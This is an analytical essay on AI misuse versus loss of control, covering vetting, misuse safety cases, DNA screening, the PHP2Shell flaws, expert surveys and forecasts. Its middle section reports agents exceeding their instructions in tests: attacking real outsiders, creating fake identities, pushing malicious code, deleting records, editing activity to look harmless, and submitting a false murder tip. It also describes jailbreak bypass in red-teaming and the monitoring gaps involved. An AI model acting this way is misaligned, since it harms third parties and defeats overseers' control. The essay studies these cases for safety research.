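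Trusted access programmes vet users before giving them stronger or less restricted models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations its strongest models for defensive security work. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber checks who its users are before giving them more freedom to do security work. There is much less public evidence on how well this vetting keeps criminals out than on how well classifiers work.

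Vetting also shuts out honest people. Large companies can easily prove who they are and what they need, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software may have no employer to vouch for them, even if thousands of companies run their code. If attackers can use a capable open-weight model while that volunteer can't get a better closed one, the restriction has made the volunteer's users less safe.

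Attackers can also get around vetting by stealing a vetted customer's account, and accounts with more access are more attractive to thieves. A passport check at sign-up doesn't show who is using the account six months later. The activist who attacked European political parties with stolen keys kept going for a month under other customers' names. A company can require a physical security key at each login, or investigate when an accountant's account starts scanning networks. These measures make stolen accounts harder to use, but they don't stop a vetted customer who turns out to be malicious.

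### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A company that uses all these layers still has to decide whether they are enough. One way to decide is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the first, the company argues that its model is unable to give dangerous help. Once the model is able to, the company can use the second kind and argue that its safeguards keep the risk tolerable.

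*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for an imaginary company. Its method converts the time testers spend getting round the safeguards into an estimate of harm.

Experts first write a set of requests that a novice planning a particular kind of attack would need to make. Testers then try to get each request answered, and the company records how long it takes. Banning testers would waste their time, so the company instead tells them when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

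The company then estimates how many people would persist for that long:

added risk = attempts per year × damage per success × (chance of success with the guarded model − chance of success with no model)

Each probability is an average over everyone who might try, some of whom would give up after two weeks and others only after a year.

Suppose an attack takes 300 questions and a novice asks ten a day, so the project takes 30 days with an unguarded model. If safeguards add two hours to each question, the project takes another 75 eight-hour days, or 105 in total. Without any model, it takes 150 days. Suppose also that 40% of would-be attackers would persist for 30 days, 5% for 105 and 2% for 150, and that all who finish are equally likely to succeed. The unguarded model then adds 38 percentage points to the share who finish, and the guarded one adds only 3. The safeguards remove about 92%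 of the added risk, even though the testers got every question answered.

This is a direct reply to the claim that safeguards fail once someone can bypass refusal, but the result depends heavily on guesses about how attackers behave. If 20% of attackers, rather than 5%, would persist for 105 days, the same safeguards would remove only about 53% of the added risk. Clymer and colleagues rely on experts for such numbers and call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is usually better than none, which seems right as long as nobody treats its output as precise.

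They also simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly becomes available to everyone. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, because attackers still have to do the rest of the project. A company that can repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. They assume that news of the jailbreak doesn't tempt more people to try, which is probably too optimistic.

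The method suits slow projects. Clymer and colleagues say a company probably couldn't respond quickly enough to much faster attacks, and they leave that problem open. Hacking is now one such attack, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over AISI's simulated network. A plan to respond within a month would not protect the victim.

The safety case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it will with customers. Clymer and colleagues thought this assumption was safe for the models of 2025, partly because those models seemed unable to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. A company that makes the same argument about a more capable model has to check the assumption again, so its safety case for misuse depends partly on evidence about the model's aims.

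### Defences that work whatever the model

None of these measures works against someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Greenblatt and Shlegeris say their plan doesn't help in that case, and they would prefer that companies not release the weights of models that make biological weapons much easier to build, at least until defences improve. Open models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so much of the protection has to come from other people's defences.

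GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* argues for preferring such defences where they are good enough, because they usually interfere less with honest use. A model that can't write about violence, for example, can't help a novelist with a violent scene. For severe harms, though, GovAI accepts that even blunt limits on a model may be justified.

In biology, one such defence is screening DNA orders. Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A supplier can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, and check who the buyer is before shipping anything that matches. The check is the same whether the buyer got the sequence from a jailbroken model, an open model or a textbook.

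Screening DNA orders also has gaps. It works only if nearly all suppliers do it, since a criminal needs just one that doesn't. Someone with a machine that makes DNA can avoid suppliers. AI design tools can produce a sequence that works like a known toxin but looks different, so suppliers have to keep updating their software, much as AI developers update classifiers. Screening also doesn't stop an attacker who steals a virus from a laboratory.

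In computing, the equivalent defence is to find and fix flaws before attackers use them. A dangerous pair of flaws tested this defence in October 2026.

### The PHP emergency

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. The two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a web server without a password. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the PHP team had known about one of them since a security audit in 2024. At the time, nobody had found a way to take over a server with it, and every possible fix risked breaking other software, so work on a fix stalled.

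*Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that the security company Calif produced a working attack on PHP during an AI-assisted audit under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. Calif reported the flaws on August 11. OpenAI and two other security companies also found them.

The public fix came ten weeks later. PHP's developers publish only source code, so the makers of Linux systems and other software each had to prepare their own corrected versions. The team also worked with companies such as Cloudflare, which filter traffic to websites, so they could start blocking attacks on sites that hadn't yet installed the fix.

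Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake, and the PHP team brought the release forward by a day, to October 21. One software supplier, Chainguard, shipped the repair more than six hours before everyone else, which let attackers study it while most servers were still exposed. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026) rejects this defence in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* because the reports don't hold up. Volker Dusch, who worked on the repair, told Barnes that people can turn a published repair into an attack much faster than before. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

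Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts on the company's monitoring servers by October 28, but only two successes, both by the same attacker. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 more successes on decoy servers that another researcher had made easy to break into. As of October 26, nobody had reported widespread break-ins.

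Two days later, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) described a more skilful attack, based on findings by the security company Dream. A hacker with suspected links to China found about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet, narrowed them to 240 that looked vulnerable, and took full control of 25 servers in four countries. Three of the servers belonged to a network affiliated with the American government, from which the hacker also stole login details.

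Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code installed on the hacker's machines, along with an AI hacking tool set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI helped write them. This evidence doesn't show which model did what, or whether anyone had to jailbreak Claude. But if Claude refused a request, the hacker could have tried a DeepSeek or Kimi model instead.

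The repairs probably contributed to the lack of mass break-ins, but the flaws were also hard to exploit. An attack depended on details such as a server's memory limit, and the hacker whom Dream traced had written one for a single make of firewall. That difficulty may not protect other servers for long. According to SC Media UK, the security company Trail of Bits says it has an attack that works on ordinary server configurations, which it has kept private. If criminals build a similar attack, any server without the repair will be in danger.

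Researchers at Cisco estimated in October that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get the repair, and Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that nearly 30 million servers had still not been updated after two weeks. The October release had also fixed one flaw only partly. On November 19, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported new repairs for seven critical flaws, including that one.

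By December 3, the trade press was asking whether the industry had overreacted (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). The modest damage doesn't settle the question, because the emergency response was meant to limit the damage. Defenders using AI had a working attack in August, more than two months before the first known attempt by anyone else, and they used that time to prepare a repair for most of the web. The repair did not depend on any AI model refusing a request. There is no equally quick way to protect people from a new virus, because immunity can't be downloaded like a software update.

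## Recorded cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions

Step 5 of the argument is that loss of control is more speculative than misuse. This was easier to defend at the start of 2026, when most of the evidence for loss of control came from laboratory experiments. During the year, AI agents attacked real companies and people although nobody had asked them to. The worst known cases happened in tests of hacking ability, so how much they show about loss of control depends on what the testers asked for, which safeguards the testers had switched off, and what stopped the agents.

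### Fake reviewers for malicious code

In July 2026, UK AISI gave agents running on seven models a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of protected data. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35.

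In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on. The model researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

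AISI had authorised the agents to attack only the simulated network, but had given them internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within its limits. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

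The maintainer refused the code. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and UK AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28. Staff stopped every run within an hour. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

### Telling the model that its target was real

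Mythos 5 had called the people it attacked "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was a simple misunderstanding, better information might have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of an agent's work with a summary. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue while another AI system simulated the internet, or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

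With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still went on attacking in every sample. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%), though with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Testers would normally put such an order in the prompt, where a model might follow it more reliably.

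Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as part of the exercise. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude's programming tool, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. A model that was just bad at weighing evidence would probably make mistakes in both directions, so the researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to finish the task.

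Other models share this problem with Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in these replays often attacked in situations where their answers to a direct question indicated that attacking would harm real people. When the team instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, answers and behaviour clearly conflicted in just three models, all versions of Claude.

### Attacks through a connection left open by mistake

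Anthropic found four similar incidents in its own hacking tests, covering seven runs. Claude was told in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As in AISI's test, the models ran without the cyber safeguards used in released products, and nobody had asked them to attack outsiders. Unlike AISI's test, these runs ended in successful break-ins.

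| Model | What it did to outsiders | How it handled signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library. It then used login details from one of the 15 systems that installed the package to get into a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
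| Unreleased research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided that it was using a copy of the entire internet, later realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

The research model may have stopped partly by luck, since it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the task. In similar reruns, Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

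Anthropic learned of the attacks only afterwards. It found three by searching about 141,000 test records, and in August it found the fourth, which had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million records from tests, training and other work, and found no other case as severe.

The company at first described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept calling the internet a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. It now thinks the models also showed biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning they kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign of goals beyond the task, coordination between agents or attempts to hide evidence. The behavior in AISI's test looks worse on the last two points, since one agent offered to collaborate with others and Mythos 5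 edited its past activity to look harmless.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites incidents involving models from two other developers. An OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and, according to a press report, a Meta model hacked another company. AISI says the prompts in these cases also asked only for a cybersecurity evaluation.

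### A false tip about a murder

Claude has also overstepped in work unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and obtained data that required a fee or an access code. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that these cases were much less severe than the attacks in its hacking tests.

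Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling in forms.

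Claude submitted a false tip through a police website without being asked to, and no one at Anthropic stopped it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28. The company then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

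Anthropic could have prevented this case by adding a line about forms to the instructions. But the task didn't involve hacking, so a test that invited an attack can't explain the case. Most cases in Anthropic's report are what the company calls "persistence", where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether it would behave as Mythos 5 had. AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers but used another AI system to simulate the whole environment, including the internet, so the model could do no damage. Constantin reports that the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects (*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026).

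Järviniemi and colleagues then compared eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

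These rates are hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might be more careful on the real internet. The later Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. They might be less careful when they don't suspect a test.

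Even an attack rate of zero can be misleading. When GPT-5.5 did not go through with an attack, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. A more capable model with the same tendencies could get past those obstacles and would attack more often.

OpenAI reports that in its own tests Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. AISI found Astra more than four times as likely to attempt this attack. Both findings could be right, since OpenAI's tests covered more kinds of restriction. OpenAI also acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

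### Early loss of control or badly run tests

Some people see these cases as early instances of the loss of control they had feared. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, written about an earlier model, argued that policymakers should consider both what a malicious user might request and what a very capable model will do with a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits. The summer's tests combined all three of those conditions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes AISI's case as part of "a growing problem of control". OpenAI now plans for severe cyber harm both from malicious people using its model and from the model itself taking unauthorised action.

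Others blame the tests. AISI asked models to hack, connected them to the internet and removed the classifiers that would have restrained them, so Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* similarly says that Anthropic's incidents began with a misconfigured network, not with "a model deciding to break out". AISI says none of its agents tried to break out of the isolated environment or attack the institute's own systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case of a model breaking through the company's own test environment to reach outside systems, though models did exploit some configuration mistakes.

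The second view explains well how the damage became possible. A properly closed network would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. Ordinary safeguards would have helped too, since Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

It is less convincing about why the models kept going. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, and in AISI's replays Mythos 5 attacked people and, when asked, said the attack would harm them. If a human security tester found an open connection to the wrong company, the client would expect them to stop and ask. The models often carried on, so badly set limits can't be the only problem.

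The classifiers were off in these cases, but AISI also switched them off in the Zero Energy test, to measure what a hacker could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone who dismisses these cases for that reason should also be cautious about that test. Some people also use agents under similar conditions. Someone who runs an open-weight agent on their own computer may well give it internet access, and has no developer's classifier to stop it.

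### Evidence that would separate the two views

Researchers could test this by stating the limits plainly in the prompt and seeing whether agents obey. If they nearly always did, bad instructions would look like a more likely cause of the recorded cases. Results so far are mixed. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 went ahead far less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack, but Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when its summary explicitly ordered it not to.

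Records of ordinary use would help even more. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic thinks it is unlikely in normal work. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has searched about 40,000 records of its past evaluations for similar behaviour, but those are also records of tests. Any test of realistic size could also miss rare failures. If an agent attacked an outsider in one of every 100,000 long tasks, a test with 1,000 runs would miss this about 99% of the time. But if customers ran ten million such tasks a day, there would be about 100 attacks daily.

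Evidence about the models' aims would matter too. In every case that Anthropic and AISI have described in detail, the agent seems to have been trying to finish its assigned task. Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" for a different behavior, where a model acts against a user's instructions because of a motivation of its own, such as protecting another model. An agent that did this outside a test and continued after its operators told it to stop would be much stronger evidence for the first view.

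Most of the detailed accounts come from organisations whose own models or tests went wrong. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, with access to records and employees, and AISI is also sharing its records with METR. An outside review could show whether the published cases are typical of those in the records.

### How far this is from catastrophe

In a catastrophic loss of control, people would be unable to stop the system. AISI stopped its agents within an hour of the alert by ending the runs and isolating the machines. No published account of these cases describes an agent that resisted being stopped or kept itself running on outside computers. The known damage is break-ins, stolen data and deleted records at a few organisations, far less than criminals have deliberately done with AI.

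An agent would need its own computers to survive a shutdown, and money or false identities to get them. Mythos 5 made some progress towards obtaining false identities. In Anthropic's test, it failed to find money for a phone number it needed to register an email address, then found a free email provider and opened an account with the software library. In AISI's test, it created several fake accounts. It was using them to complete a hacking exercise, and nothing suggests that it was trying to survive a shutdown.

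Operators also have to notice a problem before they can stop it, and they have been slow to notice. AISI's agents acted against outsiders for up to three days before the alert. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false murder tip and about seven months to find the January break-in.

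## Surveys, forecasts and studies of attention

Step 6 claims that misuse should get more attention than loss of control. Its supporters can cite expert opinion if experts rank misuse higher, and they can argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms. Researchers have studied both points.

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

The most detailed comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. They estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

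| Risk | If companies and governments carry on as usual | If they make practical, cost-effective efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |

The first row is misuse and the second is the closest to loss of control, so misuse is slightly ahead. But the third row includes both, because it covers abilities such as hacking, deception and self-copying, and the harm could come from a criminal, an AI system with bad aims or an accident. Anyone who counts the third row as loss of control could call the result a tie.

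The gap between the first two rows is also small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from about 15% to 27%. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the ratings in each row come from a different group, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

Every expert could pick their top three concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%. But the list splits misuse into three entries, and 22.1% chose a second one, large-scale disinformation and surveillance. Between 27% and 49% of the experts chose at least one of these two, depending on how many chose both. Misuse might have had a much bigger lead if it had been a single entry.

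The percentages deserve less trust than the order. Assuming practical efforts to reduce the risks, the panel gave environmental harm from AI a 12% chance of catastrophe, the same as weapons and cyberattacks. The experts may have imagined very different disasters, since a large financial loss was enough to count as a catastrophe. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Nobody asked the panel how much extra work on each risk would reduce it, and step 6 depends on that.

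### How bad is a catastrophe?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a much higher threshold, defining a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) between May 19 and June 10, 2026.

The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe on this scale a 0.08% chance of happening by 2030 if AI progressed slowly and a 1% chance if it progressed rapidly. For a catastrophe by 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

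Ten percent of the world's population is about 800 million people, or 800 times the number of deaths in the Delphi study's definition of a catastrophe. The same person could therefore reasonably answer 20% in one survey and 1% in the other. The definition may also affect how the risks rank. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would be close to a catastrophe in the Delphi study but far from one in the other survey, so a lower bar probably moves misuse up the ranking. The institute's figures for the higher bar combine misuse with loss of control, so they can't show which risk experts would rank first.

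The institute also asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% among the public. The forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Infrastructure errors, one of the most common answers, may be neither misuse nor loss of control, because nobody intends them and the operators may be able to switch the system off.

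Other surveys cover one risk in detail. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. They estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and the experts thought this risk would rise substantially if language models passed certain tests. The forecasts are useful evidence about biological misuse, but they don't show that these experts would consider misuse more pressing than loss of control.

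Small differences in wording can also mislead the people who report a survey. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel, it asked members what share of the panel would later say that the world matched each scenario of AI progress. According to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected the wording after critics objected. The two can differ because a member might expect 20% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario while thinking that scenario almost impossible.

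### Surveys that closed before the summer

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey that ran from April 30 to July 15, 2026. The survey opened soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and closed just before an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face became known. The institute's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, quotes a comment that the summer's loss-of-control incidents would surely have influenced the answers. Tkeshelashvili (2026) discloses in *AI and the Future of National Security* that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, supported the survey.

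The experts in the Delphi study finished even earlier, in November 2025, before agents attacked outsiders during hacking tests and before GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network. The attacks might have raised their estimates for loss of control, and the takeover might have raised their estimates for misuse, so it isn't clear how the ranking would have changed.

### A poor record on the speed of AI

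These estimates all depend on how fast people expect AI to improve, and most forecasters have underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

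The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, and by October, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

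Some forecasts were out of date almost as soon as people made them. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Todd reports that AI had already reached 3 hours in April, the month the survey opened.

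Other reviews are more favourable to the forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against a result of 40.7%. The big miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own very fast scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

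Superforecasters' general skill hasn't given them an advantage in predicting AI progress. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

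This record is a reason to take the rapid scenario more seriously than the slow one. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Experts also expected victims to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 under rapid progress, compared with $46 billion under slow progress. Correcting for past caution therefore makes AI look more dangerous, but it doesn't settle which risk should come first.

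Forecasters who misjudge AI test scores can also be right about AI's effects. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to check. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. If none has happened by then, the evidence favours the first forecast by only 0.99 to 0.90, or about 1.1 to 1.

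### One researcher's estimate

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger also said current risks were low. TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* reports that Hubinger called the estimate a personal view and was worried about superintelligence created by AI systems that improve themselves.

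This is far above the estimate of the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, who, even assuming rapid progress, gave a 5% chance to a disaster by 2050 that would leave most people alive.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public will take Hubinger's number for an expert estimate, although nobody has seen AI cause an extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. That is a good reason not to treat the number as a measurement, but it applies equally to a confident estimate of 0.1%.

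### Does talk of extinction distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different harms from AI.

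As intended, the headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The 0.12-point rise could easily be chance after a correction for the number of hypotheses.

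That correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false positives on average.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but after the correction the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. Participants consistently thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

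This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people stop caring about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. It also can't show how legislators or funders behave, because survey participants can rate every risk highly, whereas legislators have limited time and funders have limited money. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

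The comparison also differs from the one in step 6. The immediate harms in the experiments included biased decisions and job losses, which are mostly not misuse. A biological attack using AI would be both misuse and a catastrophe, and someone could worry about extinction because of misuse alone.

Showing that institutions are distracted requires evidence for more steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses a version of the claim in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. It suggests that ChatGPT may explain both the investment and the talk of extinction, and that companies still have to worry about immediate harms that damage their brands. But it accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from those harms.

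Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention very well. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that campaigns built around extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises when people hear about closer harms, such as losing their jobs.

### Counting money and staff

How institutions divide money, staff and research papers between the two risks would be better evidence, but there doesn't seem to be a reliable public count. Anthropic reported that it doubled its safeguards staff in the month before releasing Claude Fable 5. This shows that its work on misuse was growing, but not how that work compared with its work on loss of control.

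One difficulty is that some work, such as monitoring what a model does, addresses both misuse and loss of control. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, of whom 30 work only on misuse, 20 only on loss of control and 50 on both. Misuse gets 30% of the staff without the shared group and 80% with it. For loss of control, the figures are 20% and 70%.

The answer also depends on whose work counts. Banks employ people to stop fraud, and security companies repair software that criminals attack with or without AI. Including them would make spending on misuse look enormous, while a count limited to grants for AI safety research might show more spending on loss of control. To test the claim about distraction, researchers would need several years of figures showing whether work on misuse shrank, or grew more slowly than it otherwise would have, as talk of extinction increased.

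## Arguments over which risk should come first

Settling step 6 would require judging how much attention each risk deserves, even with a reliable count of money and staff. People who argue about this disagree on facts, such as whether advanced AI will act on aims of its own, and on method, such as whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by eight billion deaths.

### AI as an ordinary technology

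Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for worrying about misuse before loss of control. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people and organisations will stay in charge of it.

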